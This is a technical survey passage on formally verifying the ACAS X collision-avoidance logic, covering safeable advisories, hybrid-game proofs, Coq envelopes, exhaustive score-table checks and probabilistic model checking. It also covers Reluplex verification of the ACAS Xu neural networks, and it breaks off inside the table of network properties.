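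For example, suppose both aircraft fly level, with the intruder 10,000 ft ahead and 50 ft below, and they close at 500 ft/s. ACAS X advises DND. A pilot who stays level complies with DND and has an NMAC 19 seconds later, so DND fails the test. But ACAS X reconsiders its advisory every second, and a climb that begins 15 seconds in would still prevent the NMAC if the pilot responds immediately.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore call an advisory safeable if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. They built a test for this in three steps and proved a theorem about each in KeYmaera X. All three theorems assume that the pilot responds immediately.

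### Building the safeable region

The original test for a climb advisory considers only the lowest path the ownship might take. If the system may later reverse the advisory, the highest path matters too, because the descent would start from there. Jeannin and colleagues therefore limit the pilot's upward acceleration, usually to half of gravity, and the climb rate, usually to 10,000 ft/min, which keeps the ownship between a lower and an upper path. An advisory passes if, while the aircraft are close horizontally, the intruder is either always more than 100 ft below the lower path or always more than 100 ft above the upper path. In the previous section's example of CL1500 with an immediate response, the intruder had to be less than 336 ft above the ownship. Now the advisory also passes if the intruder is more than about 2,740 ft above.

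The next step cuts off both paths after $\varepsilon$ seconds. This test guarantees very little by itself. With the intruder 10,000 ft away and closing at 500 ft/s, every advisory passes for $\varepsilon = 5$, because the aircraft cannot collide in that time. The theorem doesn't guarantee safety after $\varepsilon$ seconds either. The system must then issue a new advisory that passes, and if there is none, dL discards the run, so the theorem holds without ruling out a collision.

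The last step adds a second advisory, which the pilot could follow forever. Let $h_1$ and $v_1$ be the ownship's height and vertical rate at the end of the lower path, and $h_2$ and $v_2$ those at the end of the upper path. A climb-type advisory is safeable if

$$
\big(L^{\varepsilon} \wedge L_{\text{climb}}(r-r_v\varepsilon,\ h-h_1,\ v_1)\big)\ \vee\ \big(U^{\varepsilon} \wedge L_{\text{descend}}(r-r_v\varepsilon,\ h-h_2,\ v_2)\big).
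$$

$L^{\varepsilon}$ means that the intruder is safely below the lower path for the first $\varepsilon$ seconds, and $U^{\varepsilon}$ that it is safely above the upper path. $L_{\text{climb}}$ and $L_{\text{descend}}$ are the original safety test, applied to the strongest climb and the strongest descent available at that moment. Checking the climb from the lowest path is enough, because every other pilot who complied will be at least as high and climbing at least as fast. The same reasoning applies to the descent from the highest path.

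In the DND example, take $\varepsilon = 5$ and suppose that the strongest later advisories are a climb and a descent at 2,500 ft/min, or 41.7 ft/s. The lower path is level, and 14 seconds remain after it ends. With an acceleration of $g/4$, the later climb works if the intruder's height above the ownship is less than

$$41.7\times 14-\frac{41.7^2}{2\times 8.04}-100\;\approx\;375\text{ ft.}$$

DND alone is safe only if the intruder is more than 100 ft below, so being able to climb later makes a large difference. The limit with both is slightly better than the 336 ft for CL1500, because the later climb is steeper.

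The theorem is that no NMAC occurs as long as every advisory is safeable. The system should also never get stuck, since the test has already found an advisory for the next step, though Jeannin and colleagues note that they did not formally prove this.

### Correctable advisories that still fail

The safeable test fixes the later advisory in advance, checking whether a single climb or a single descent would work for every pilot who complied with the first advisory. ACAS X chooses that advisory later, when it can take into account what the pilot has done.

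In the same example, a pilot who receives DND may also pull up at half of gravity. After five seconds, the ownship is 201 ft higher and climbing at 80 ft/s. Even if the pilot then reverses to the strongest descent, the ownship can be 539 ft above its original altitude when the horizontal distance reaches 500 ft. The reversal therefore passes only if the intruder is more than 639 ft above that original altitude, and DND fails for any intruder between 375 and 639 ft above it.

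If the intruder is 500 ft above, the system can advise a pilot who has stayed level to descend, and one who has pulled up hard to keep climbing until well above the intruder. One of these advisories also works for every pilot in between, so the encounter is correctable even though DND fails the test. There would be little reason for ACAS X to show DND against an intruder so far above, but Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that the test can reject correctable advisories in this way. When they compared the test with the score table, it still left far fewer counterexamples than the original test.

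### An intruder that levels off

The safeable region still relies on the intruder holding its vertical rate. But Jeannin and colleagues point out that an aircraft climbing or descending fast may be more likely to level off than to continue.

Suppose the ownship is level and the intruder is 500 ft below, climbing at 1,500 ft/min. The distance is again 10,000 ft and the closing speed 500 ft/s. If the intruder continues, the aircraft will be at almost the same altitude when they meet. DES1500, a descent at 1,500 ft/min or more, passes the original test, because after 19 seconds the ownship will be at least 436 ft below its starting altitude and the intruder will be only 25 ft below that altitude.

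If the intruder instead levels off immediately, at a quarter of gravity, it stops 461 ft below the ownship's original altitude. A pilot who descends exactly as advised is within about 25 ft of the intruder's new altitude while the aircraft are close horizontally, which is an NMAC. This happens even though the advisory passed the test and the pilot followed it. Only the intruder's maneuver, an ordinary one, differed from the model.

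### Two pilots with independent choices

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) lets the intruder maneuver. It replaces the hybrid program with a hybrid game, in which two players make the choices. KeYmaera X also supports differential game logic, which extends dL to such games. In this logic, the formula $[\alpha]P$ means that the ownship has a winning strategy, a way of making its choices so that $P$ holds whatever the other player does.

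Apart from the advisory and some conditions on the motion, the game with vertical maneuvers looks like this:

$$
\big(a_o:=*;\ ?(-a_{max}\le a_o\le a_{max})\big)^{d};\ \ \big(a_i:=*;\ ?(-c\le a_i\le c);\ \{r'=-r_v,\ h'=-v,\ v'=a_o-a_i\}\big)^{*}
$$

The superscript $d$ means that the ownship's pilot chooses first, picking an acceleration $a_o$. The intruder then picks an acceleration $a_i$ and may change it any number of times before the ownship can respond. Cleaveland and colleagues chose this order because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The opposing player also picks the advisory, so the theorem covers every advisory that passes the test.

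The winning strategy for a climb is to accelerate upward at $a_{lo}+c$ until the ownship reaches the target rate relative to the intruder, and then at $c$. Even if the intruder accelerates upward as hard as it can, the relative acceleration is at least $a_{lo}$ at first and never negative afterward. The ownship therefore stays on or above the old nominal trajectory relative to the intruder, so the original safe region remains valid.

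To guarantee escape from a maneuvering intruder, the ownship must be able to outmaneuver it, so $a_{max}\ge a_{lo}+c$. With the usual values $a_{max}=g/2$ and $a_{lo}=g/4$, the intruder may accelerate vertically at no more than $g/4$. Some such bound is necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more maneuverable aircraft.

Jeannin and colleagues' earlier theorems show that every pilot who complies is safe, whereas the game theorem shows only that some way of flying is safe. DES1500 still meets this weaker condition in the example of the intruder that levels off. When the system issued the advisory, the two aircraft were expected to separate at 3,000 ft/min, with half of that rate coming from the intruder's climb. Once the intruder has leveled off, the winning strategy requires the ownship to descend at 3,000 ft/min. A pilot who descends at the advised 1,500 ft/min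 still has the NMAC.

The strategy can also require climb rates that an airliner can't reach, because this model doesn't limit climb rate and the ownship keeps accelerating at $c$ even if the intruder never maneuvers. With $c=g/4$, a level ownship that follows the strategy after CL1500 would be climbing at about 10,000 ft/min after 19 seconds, twice the highest rate that Jeannin and colleagues give for a typical encounter.

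Cleaveland and colleagues also proved a game version of the safeable theorem, which does limit the relative vertical rate. It requires $a_{up}>a_{lo}+2c$, where $a_{up}$ is the upper limit on acceleration from the two-sided region. With the usual values, the intruder's acceleration must stay below $g/8$. The strategy also requires the ownship to respond at the exact moment the relative rate is about to leave the permitted range, but a real pilot needs several seconds to respond.

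In a separate game, the intruder maneuvers horizontally. It can change the closing speed at any time to anything between zero and a maximum $v_{max}$, but it cannot turn back. An advisory must be safe for every closing speed in this range. For CL1500 and a level ownship, this adds no restriction if $v_{max}$ is the 500 ft/s of the example, because the ownship will be higher if the intruder arrives later. But an advisory such as DND1000, which lets the ownship keep descending, is never safe against a level intruder ahead, because the intruder could delay its arrival until the ownship has descended to its altitude.

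None of these games allows both horizontal and vertical maneuvers, and Cleaveland and colleagues left horizontal maneuvers in the safeable game for future work. The arithmetic was already demanding. KeYmaera X checked the 163-step tactic proof for the simplest game in 18 seconds, but the proof for the safeable game with vertical maneuvers had 2,782 steps and took 23 minutes.

### Envelopes around a planned sequence of maneuvers

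A group at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory became the independent verification team for ACAS X in 2013. It needed a test for real encounters, including those in which the intruder also carries ACAS X and follows its own advisories. *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2017) presents such a test, built in Coq, a general-purpose proof assistant. Coq had no version of dL, so the team proved the basic facts about vertical motion from scratch. Using Coq later allowed them to reason about the sines and cosines that turns require.

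The test treats horizontal and vertical motion separately. The user first supplies the time intervals in which the aircraft might be within 500 ft horizontally. These can come from any correct analysis of the horizontal motion. In one example, two aircraft on circular paths could be that close from 11.2 to 20.7 seconds and again from 43.5 to 53.0 seconds.

The user then describes each aircraft's vertical flight as a sequence of maneuvers. Each has a duration, a range of vertical rates to reach or maintain, and limits on acceleration. A delayed response or a level-off is another maneuver in the sequence. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that an aircraft that flies within these limits stays between an upper and a lower path made of parabolas and straight lines. The test subtracts the upper path of one aircraft and a further 100 ft from the lower path of the other. If the difference is positive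 throughout a conflict interval, the aircraft are safely apart. This difference is at most a quadratic polynomial on each piece, so the computer only has to check its roots. The same aircraft must stay on top throughout an interval, but the two may exchange places between intervals.

This test catches the error in the level-off example. If the intruder can fly at any vertical rate from zero to 1,500 ft/min and change it at up to $g/4$, then after 19 seconds it can be anywhere from 25 to 461 ft below the ownship's original altitude. If the ownship follows DES1500, it will be at least 436 ft below that altitude, so the two ranges overlap and the advisory fails the test. CL1500 passes because the ownship will be at least 461 ft above the highest altitude the intruder can reach.

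Cleaveland and colleagues object that the user must know the intruder's whole sequence of maneuvers beforehand. This is true, but a maneuver can be defined broadly, as the example shows. The user need not specify when the intruder will level off, although fewer advisories pass if the time is left open. The guarantee covers every pilot who stays within the limits, and it can allow for a late response and for errors in the intruder's measured altitude.

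### When two turning aircraft can meet

The vertical test works for turning aircraft if the conflict intervals are known. *Envelopes and Waves* (Kouskoulas, Machado and colleagues, 2022) calculates them for aircraft that each make one turn. Each aircraft follows a circular arc to a new bearing, then flies straight. The radius, final bearing and speed are unknown but lie within given ranges. The radius stays fixed during the turn, while the speed may vary throughout.

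To find out when an aircraft might reach a point $p$, one needs the shortest and the longest permitted path to it:

$$t_{\text{earliest}}(p)=\frac{d_{\min}(p)}{s_{\max}},\qquad t_{\text{latest}}(p)=\frac{d_{\max}(p)}{s_{\min}},$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the limits on speed. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that, for turns in the same direction, a larger radius always gives a longer path to the same point. The extreme paths therefore use the smallest and largest radius, except where the limits on bearing or the position of the point rule these out.

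If the ownship's paths to a point are between 8,000 and 9,000 ft long and its speed is between 400 and 500 ft/s, it can arrive between 16 and 22.5 seconds from now. If the intruder can arrive between 20 and 26 seconds from now, the two aircraft can collide there only between 20 and 22.5 seconds from now. The proofs of these results, including the basic geometry of turns, take about 40,000 lines in Coq.

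But the aircraft could meet at infinitely many points. Kouskoulas and colleagues therefore divide the area that both can reach into polygons. In each polygon they replace the exact arrival times with simpler bounds, which they also proved. The final calculation, which finds when the possible positions of the two aircraft overlap, still rests partly on informal geometric arguments. The theorems also cover only aircraft that reach exactly the same point. Covering an NMAC would require widening the positions by 500 ft, which Kouskoulas and colleagues have experimented with but not yet proved correct.

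### Assumptions dropped and kept

| Model | Drops the assumption that | Still assumes that |
|---|---|---|
| Safeable regions | the pilot follows each advisory forever | the intruder flies straight, the pilot responds at once, and one later advisory suits every earlier path |
| Game with vertical maneuvers | the intruder keeps its vertical rate | the closing speed is constant, and the ownship's pilot responds at once and flies a winning strategy |
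| Game with horizontal maneuvers | the closing speed is constant | the intruder keeps its vertical rate and does not turn back, and each advisory is safe forever |
| Coq proofs on vertical maneuvers | the intruder keeps its vertical rate and the pilot responds at once | the user knows the sequence of maneuvers, their limits and the times of horizontal conflict |
| Coq proofs on turns | the aircraft fly straight horizontally | each aircraft makes one turn of fixed radius and then flies straight |

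## Checking the ACAS X table against the proved regions

Checking whether an encounter starts in a safe region takes only arithmetic, because the theorem about that region already covers every later moment of the encounter. Jeannin and colleagues could therefore check the real ACAS X score table without loading it into a theorem prover. At each cut-point, their program looks up the advisory with the best score, then evaluates the explicit formula for that advisory using the positions and speeds of the two aircraft.

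In the earlier head-on example with an immediate response, CL1500 was safe if the intruder was less than 336 ft above the ownship. The cut-points at these altitudes are 50 ft apart, so CL1500 would pass the check at 300 ft and fail it at 350 ft, without any simulation of the flight that follows.

When an advisory fails, the program checks the others. If one of them passes, the cut-point is a counterexample, because ACAS X could have issued that advisory instead. If none passes, the state is unresolvable, and no change to the table would give it an advisory that passes.

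Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first tried this on a small part of run 12, the July 2014 version of the table. They checked 4,461,600 head-on states with no previous advisory, assuming an immediate response. The table's advisory failed in 44,306 of them, about 1%. In 11,524 of these states the intruder was too close for any advisory to work, and in the other 32,782 a different advisory passed.

### Every cut-point of run 13

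The next comparison, also published in 2015, covered the whole grid of run 13, then the latest version for airliners. The grid has seven dimensions:

| Quantity | Number of values | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal distance | 101 | 0 to 200,000 ft |
| Relative horizontal speed | 187 | 0 to 2,500 ft/s |
| Angle of the relative velocity (180° is head-on) | 37 | 0° to 180° |
| Relative altitude | 45 | −8,000 to 8,000 ft |
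| Vertical rate of the ownship | 25 | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min |
| Vertical rate of the intruder | 25 | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min |
| Previous advisory, and whether the pilot is following it | 33 | |

Multiplying the number of values for each quantity gives 648,591,384,375 cut-points. ACAS X stores far fewer entries because it uses two tables in succession. A timing table with 698,819 points uses the horizontal distance, speed and angle to give the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A second table with 38,053,125 points contains the scores for that time and the other quantities. Any combination of entries might produce a bad advisory, so Jeannin and colleagues checked them all. They could not use symmetry to reduce the work, because the table need not give equivalent advisories for mirror-image encounters.

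| Pilot responds | Counterexamples | Safe or unresolvable |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 s | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) |
| Immediately | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) |

The 97.7% figure includes both the provably safe part of the table and the unresolvable states, in which every available advisory fails. The 2015 results do not give separate figures for the two groups.

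For about 84% of the combinations of distance and angle in the grid, an NMAC is also impossible in the model whatever the aircraft do vertically, because they are flying apart or will miss each other horizontally by more than 500 ft. For example, an intruder 10,000 ft away whose course is 5° from head-on will pass 872 ft to one side. The counterexamples therefore make up about 15% of the cut-points at which an NMAC is possible.

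Neither percentage is a probability of an unsafe advisory in flight, because the grid includes states that aircraft hardly ever reach. In one published counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 10,000 ft/min and closing on the intruder at almost 1,400 knots.

### A climb interrupted by "do not climb"

One counterexample revealed a fault in the table itself. Two aircraft are flying head-on, 4,000 ft apart and closing at 180 ft/s. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 ft/min, and the intruder, 1,200 ft higher, is descending at the same rate. The table's advisory is DNC. The following altitudes are relative to the ownship's starting altitude and assume that the pilot responds immediately:

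| Time | Horizontal distance | Intruder | Ownship without an advisory | Ownship following DNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4,000 ft | 1,200 ft | 0 ft | 0 ft |
| 12 s | 1,840 ft | 600 ft | 600 ft | 155 ft |
| 19.4 s | 500 ft | 228 ft | 972 ft | 155 ft |
| 22.2 s | 0 ft | 89 ft | 1,111 ft | 155 ft |

Without an advisory, the aircraft would pass through the same altitude while still 1,840 ft apart, and the ownship would be 744 ft above the intruder when the horizontal distance reached 500 ft. A pilot who follows DNC levels off after gaining 155 ft, and the intruder then descends to the ownship's altitude just as the two aircraft meet, causing an NMAC that would not have happened without the advisory. CL1500 passes the test, because even a pilot who immediately reduced the climb to 1,500 ft/min would be about 258 ft above the intruder at 19.4 seconds.

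After inspecting the table, Jeannin and colleagues identified inaccurate estimates of the horizontal timing as a major cause. For example, if the aircraft were going to meet after 12 seconds instead of 22, continuing to climb would cause a collision, and DNC would keep the ownship 445 ft below the intruder. This counterexample led the developers to begin improving the timing estimates.

In their longer article, Jeannin and colleagues describe the same behavior in a similar encounter and report that the ACAS X team had found it independently by simulation. The comparison covers only the first advisory, and in the example ACAS X would have had more than ten seconds to reverse or strengthen DNC.

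Other counterexamples are less worrying. In one, the aircraft are closing at only 10 ft/s and would pass 498 ft apart. An NMAC happens only if the pilot receives DNC and first climbs more steeply for three seconds. In another, ACAS X issues COC while an intruder 1,000 ft above is descending at 3,000 ft/min. If the ownship climbs for a second and then follows DES1500, the intruder catches up with it. The NMAC begins more than 30 seconds after the start, when the aircraft are 484 ft apart horizontally and just under 100 ft apart vertically. ACAS X would have plenty of time to change its advisory before then.

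### Sixteen assumptions about the pilot

The longer article repeats the comparison with 16 pilot models and adds the safeable test. Jeannin and colleagues created the models by combining four pairs of response times with four limits on how hard the pilot may accelerate before complying. The check took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers with 48 cores each.

For the original safe condition, they included only states in which the previous advisory was COC, about 196 billion by their count. COC is one of the 33 values for the previous advisory and should account for about 20 billion cut-points, so the count must include other values. Between 14.8 and 15.5 billion states were counterexamples, and 10.4 to 13.5 billion were unresolvable. With a three-second delay and a limit of $g/3$, about 7.6% were counterexamples and 5.9% were unresolvable, so about 86% passed. This is the nearest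 available figure for the share proved safe, and it too includes all the states in which the aircraft would miss each other anyway.

The safeable test produced far fewer counterexamples. The table gives their number in millions. The first time in each table heading is when the pilot starts to follow the first advisory, and the second is when the pilot starts to follow a later one.

| Acceleration limit before complying | 0 s, 1 s | 1 s, 2 s | 3 s, 5 s | 5 s, 7 s |
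|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | 266.3 | 99.7 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| $g/6$ | 310.0 | 117.2 | 101.4 | 164.9 |
| $g/3$ | 353.2 | 138.6 | 277.7 | 544.7 |
| $g/2$ | 398.9 | 163.6 | 668.8 | 898.7 |

Allowing a later correction removes at least 94% of the counterexamples under every setting. As the engineers had said, most of the failures came from assuming that the pilot follows one advisory forever.

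In the first row, the number of counterexamples falls as the pilot becomes slower. A state counts as a counterexample only if some other advisory passes, and fewer advisories pass when the pilot takes longer to respond. The fall therefore does not mean that ACAS X works better with slow pilots. Across the same row, the number of unresolvable states rises from 11.03 to 11.64 billion.

The largest entry in the table is 28 times the smallest, although the score table is the same in every case. The number of uncorrectable advisories in the score table depends on assumptions about what a pilot might do.

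### A descent that no later advisory can correct

In one safeable counterexample, the pilot behaves quite normally. The pilot holds a steady vertical rate, starts to follow the first advisory after five seconds, and would start to follow a second after seven.

The ownship is descending at 2,000 ft/min. The intruder is 1,500 ft away and 300 ft above, descending at 3,000 ft/min. The aircraft are closing at 90 ft/s and will pass 388 ft apart, so they are within 500 ft horizontally from 12.6 to 19.6 seconds after the start. ACAS X issues MDES, which tells the pilot to maintain at least the current rate of descent.

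After MDES, ACAS X can either strengthen the descent or reverse it, and neither works:

- **Strengthening the descent.** The strongest descend advisory is 2,500 ft/min, so the intruder still descends faster. By 19.6 seconds it is only about 75 ft above the ownship.
- **Reversing to a climb.** The pilot starts pulling up after seven seconds. Even with an acceleration of $g/3$, the ownship is only about 78 ft above the intruder at 12.6 seconds.

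If ACAS X had issued CL1500 at the start, the pilot would have begun pulling up two seconds earlier. With the weaker acceleration of $g/4$, the ownship would have been about 140 ft above the intruder at 12.6 seconds, and the gap would have kept growing. The theorem therefore confirms that CL1500 would have been a better first advisory, provided the intruder kept descending at the same rate.

### From counterexamples to simulated encounters

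Jeannin and colleagues used many of the original counterexamples as starting points for simulations of the full system. ACAS X resolved many of these encounters with later advisories. The researchers then built short, demanding encounters from the safeable counterexamples and gave them to the designers for further testing.

Kouskoulas and colleagues, from the independent verification team, report that the first comprehensive run took nearly a month to set up and complete, and returned so many unsafe examples that the team had difficulty characterizing them. They could not prove the whole table safe, since many counterexamples would remain in it, so they set out to find where ACAS X was safe and where it was dangerous. They also report that their analysis of early versions found hundreds of millions of unsafe conditions that standard simulation and testing had missed, although simulation had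 found the "do not climb" problem.

The team later applied its own test, proved in Coq, to run 15, the final version. Both aircraft now carried ACAS X and followed coordinated advisories. The pilots responded to the first advisory after five seconds and to each later one after three seconds. Of 589,560 states chosen from the table, 29,295 were safeable counterexamples. The team simulated these with the full system, with both aircraft otherwise flying straight, and 3,301 ended in an NMAC.

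About one counterexample in nine therefore led to an NMAC when the rest of ACAS X was running. This proportion may not hold for the whole table, because the team examined only a small part of it. In all 3,301 dangerous states, the aircraft were closing slowly, at 10 to 200 ft/s. At 100 ft/s, an intruder can take ten seconds to cross the NMAC volume.

In one such encounter, the intruder was descending at 8,500 ft/min and the ownship at 2,500 ft/min, on nearly parallel paths. ACAS X told the ownship not to descend and the intruder to maintain its vertical rate, and an NMAC followed 12 seconds later. According to Kouskoulas and colleagues, the safe choice was to tell the intruder not to descend and the ownship to maintain its rate.

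They traced the pattern to a flawed assumption about how long two aircraft can remain close horizontally. The simple version of the MDP assumes that an NMAC can happen only at the instant $\tau$ reaches zero. An advisory that gives enough vertical separation at that instant can still fail a few seconds later if the aircraft are closing slowly. The developers were working on the problem when the article appeared in 2017. Tracing the pattern was more useful to them than a list of billions of cut-points because it identified a single assumption they could change.

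### Between the cut-points

Because ACAS X interpolates the scores, the advisory with the best score between cut-points may not be the best at any of the neighboring ones. A simple example with invented scores shows how this can happen:

| Advisory | Score at one cut-point | Score halfway | Score at the next cut-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL1500 | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| DES1500 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| COC | −4 | −4 | −4 |

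CL1500 is best at the first cut-point and DES1500 at the second, but COC is best halfway between them. Both cut-points could pass the comparison even if COC were unsafe there. The gaps between cut-points can be large. For example, the table has no cut-points between 4,000 and 8,000 ft of relative altitude.

The formulas for the proved regions apply to every state, whether or not it is in the grid. The difficulty is determining which advisories can have the best score somewhere in a cell, the block of states between neighboring cut-points. If the same advisory is best at every corner, it is best throughout the cell. For the remaining cells, Jeannin and colleagues proposed flagging any cell in which some advisory is unsafe somewhere and best somewhere, even if at different points. A computer could then divide the flagged cells into smaller ones and check them again. Jeannin and colleagues had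 a method for turning this check into a series of simpler optimization problems, but in 2017 Kouskoulas and colleagues still listed guarantees between the cut-points as missing from a complete verification.

The comparison also assumes that the positions and speeds of both aircraft are known exactly, so it leaves out ACAS X's averaging over possible states, which can change the advisory. It omits the online costs because including them would have made the calculation several orders of magnitude larger. An advisory that passes or fails at a cut-point could therefore differ from the one a pilot hears in the same encounter.

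### How likely the bad outcomes are

A counterexample may require a very unlikely flight, but the comparison does not measure how unlikely. Probabilistic model checking can measure this by calculating the chance of a specified outcome from every state of a model in which events have probabilities. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, applied it to an early published version of the ACAS X MDP with about 4.8 million states.

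In the model, the probability of an NMAC was at most $6.92 \times 10^{-4}$ from any starting state 40 seconds before the aircraft lost horizontal separation. If the pilot always responded immediately, it was at most $2.30 \times 10^{-8}$, so almost all the risk came from pilots who responded late or not at all. One of the most likely remaining NMACs required the intruder to start climbing and then reduce its climb just as ACAS X issued a descend advisory to the ownship.

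One part of the table looked suspicious. When both aircraft were level, less than 100 ft apart in altitude and within about 12 seconds of meeting, the table showed COC although an NMAC was likely. The method also showed that the chance of getting into such a situation was at most 0.3% from any starting state.

von Essen and Giannakopoulou found another undesirable behavior, in which ACAS X advises a climb for two seconds, switches to COC, and then advises a descent. They suspected that the penalties encouraged this, because going through COC might cost less than reversing the advisory directly.

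The spacing of the cut-points affected these results. For the same table, the average probability of an NMAC over the starting states was $4.85 \times 10^{-4}$ on a coarse grid and $2.90 \times 10^{-4}$ on a much finer one. Simulation without a grid gave about $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$, so the coarse grid nearly doubled the estimated risk.

In *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016), Genin, Schmidt and colleagues calculated such probabilities for every state of a model of flight and ACAS X, and the most likely paths to each outcome. They confirmed many of their observations in more detailed simulations of the full system.

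These probabilities depend on how accurate the underlying model is, and an analysis that uses the same MDP as the table can repeat the table's mistakes. Giannakopoulou, Guck and Schumann (2016), in *Exploring Model Quality for ACAS X*, point out that the MDP is not part of the finished system, so standard certification tests it only indirectly, by checking that ACAS X performs at least as well as TCAS. They therefore developed measures of how well the MDP matches the real world. The model that von Essen and Giannakopoulou checked could not have revealed the problem with slow encounters, because it too counts an NMAC only at the instant when the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The proved regions could reveal it because they cover the whole time that the aircraft are close.

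## Neural networks that compress the ACAS Xu table, and proofs about single decisions

The ACAS Xu table for turn advisories takes up more than 2 GB, and engineers were concerned about the memory it would need on certified avionics hardware. Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to reproduce its scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the networks need less than 3 MB.

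Compressing the table into a neural network makes the logic harder to check. A computer can look up every cut-point of a table, as Jeannin and colleagues did for airliners, but a network has no cut-points. It calculates scores for any input from thousands of numbers that a human reader cannot interpret. Katz and colleagues note that engineers had tested earlier versions of the logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a wrong advisory in a situation they did not cover.

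### From one table to 45 small networks

Two of the table's seven inputs take only a few values in the compressed version. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose vertical separation has nine, from 0 to 100 seconds. Each of the 45 combinations has its own network, which takes the other five inputs: the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

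Each network outputs five scores, one each for COC, a weak left turn, a weak right turn (both 1.5° per second), a strong left turn and a strong right turn (both 3° per second). The scores are costs, so the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Between the inputs and outputs are six layers of 50 units. Each unit multiplies the values of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. Engineers call this last step a rectified linear unit (ReLU):

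$$\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

A network of this size has 13,305 weights and constants. All 45 networks together have about 600,000, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each.

Training adjusts the network's weights until its scores are close to the table's for a large but finite set of inputs. The network can sometimes perform better than the table because its scores vary smoothly, while the table's jump from one cell to the next. But training does not guarantee the network's behavior for other inputs.

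### Does any input in this box give a forbidden output?

To verify a network, one chooses a box, meaning a range for each input, and a forbidden output. For example, the box might contain all situations with an intruder close ahead, and the forbidden output might be COC. The question is whether there is an input $x$ such that

$$l_i \le x_i \le u_i \ \text{ for every input } i \quad\text{and}\quad N(x) \text{ is forbidden,}$$

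where $N(x)$ stands for the five scores. If there is such an input, it is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. If there is none, the network never gives the forbidden output anywhere in the box, which contains infinitely many inputs.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. A unit is active if it passes its value on unchanged and inactive if it outputs zero. If we knew which units were active, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could answer the question quickly. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ possible combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case efficiently. Their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids checking most of these combinations in practice.

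### A network with two units

A version of their own small example shows how. The network has one input $x$, two ReLU units and one output $y$. Reluplex treats the value of a unit before the ReLU and the value after it as two separate variables:

$$a=x,\quad a^+=\max(0,a),\qquad b=-x,\quad b^+=\max(0,b),\qquad y=a^++b^+.$$

The output is simply the absolute value of $x$. Suppose that an output of 0.5 or more is forbidden and that $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Reluplex sets every variable to zero and then repairs one fault at a time:

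| Step | $x$ | $a$ | $a^+$ | $b$ | $b^+$ | $y$ | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $y$ is below 0.5 |
| Raise $y$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $y$ differs from $a^++b^+$ |
| Raise $a^+$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $a^+$ differs from $\max(0,a)$ |
| Raise $a$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $a$ differs from $x$ |
| Raise $x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $b$ differs from $-x$ |
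| Lower $b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

The input $x=0.5$ is a counterexample. Most of these repairs are ordinary simplex steps. Reluplex adds the one that raises $a$, which makes a unit's two values consistent again. Reluplex never had to split the problem into cases based on whether a unit was active.

Now let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and forbid only outputs of 1.5 or more. No such output exists, but repairs alone do not show this. For instance, $a^+=1$ and $b^+=0.5$ add up to 1.5, but $a^+$ needs $x=1$ and $b^+$ needs $x=-0.5$, so each repair undoes another. After five repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases:

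- If $a$ is zero or more, so is $x$. Then $b$ is zero or less, $b^+$ is zero, and $y=x$, which is at most 1.
- If $a$ is zero or less, $a^+$ is zero and $y=-x$, which is also at most 1.

Neither case reaches 1.5, which proves the property. Two units have four combinations, but two cases were enough because deciding the first unit also decided the second. The same happens on a larger scale in the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the limits on the remaining values decided all the other units.

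"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" compares Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per question. The best of the five solved three questions. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

### Ten properties of the prototype networks

Katz and colleagues then wrote ten properties that the networks should have. Some apply to most of the networks and others to only one.

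| | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder more than 9 nautical miles away and much slower | COC score of 1,500 or less | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | As in property 1 | COC does not have the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft straight ahead, flying toward the ownship | Not COC | 42 | 42 proved |
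| 4 | Intruder at the same distance ahead, flying away but slower than the ownship | Not COC | 42 | 42 proved |
| 5 | Intruder 250 to 400 ft away, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 ft away and well to one side or behind | COC | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | 100 s until the aircraft lose vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | As in property 7, after a weak left advisory, with the intruder behind | COC or weak left | 1 | Violated |
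| 9 | Intruder 2,000 to 7,000 ft away, after a weak right advisory | Strong left | 1 | Proved |
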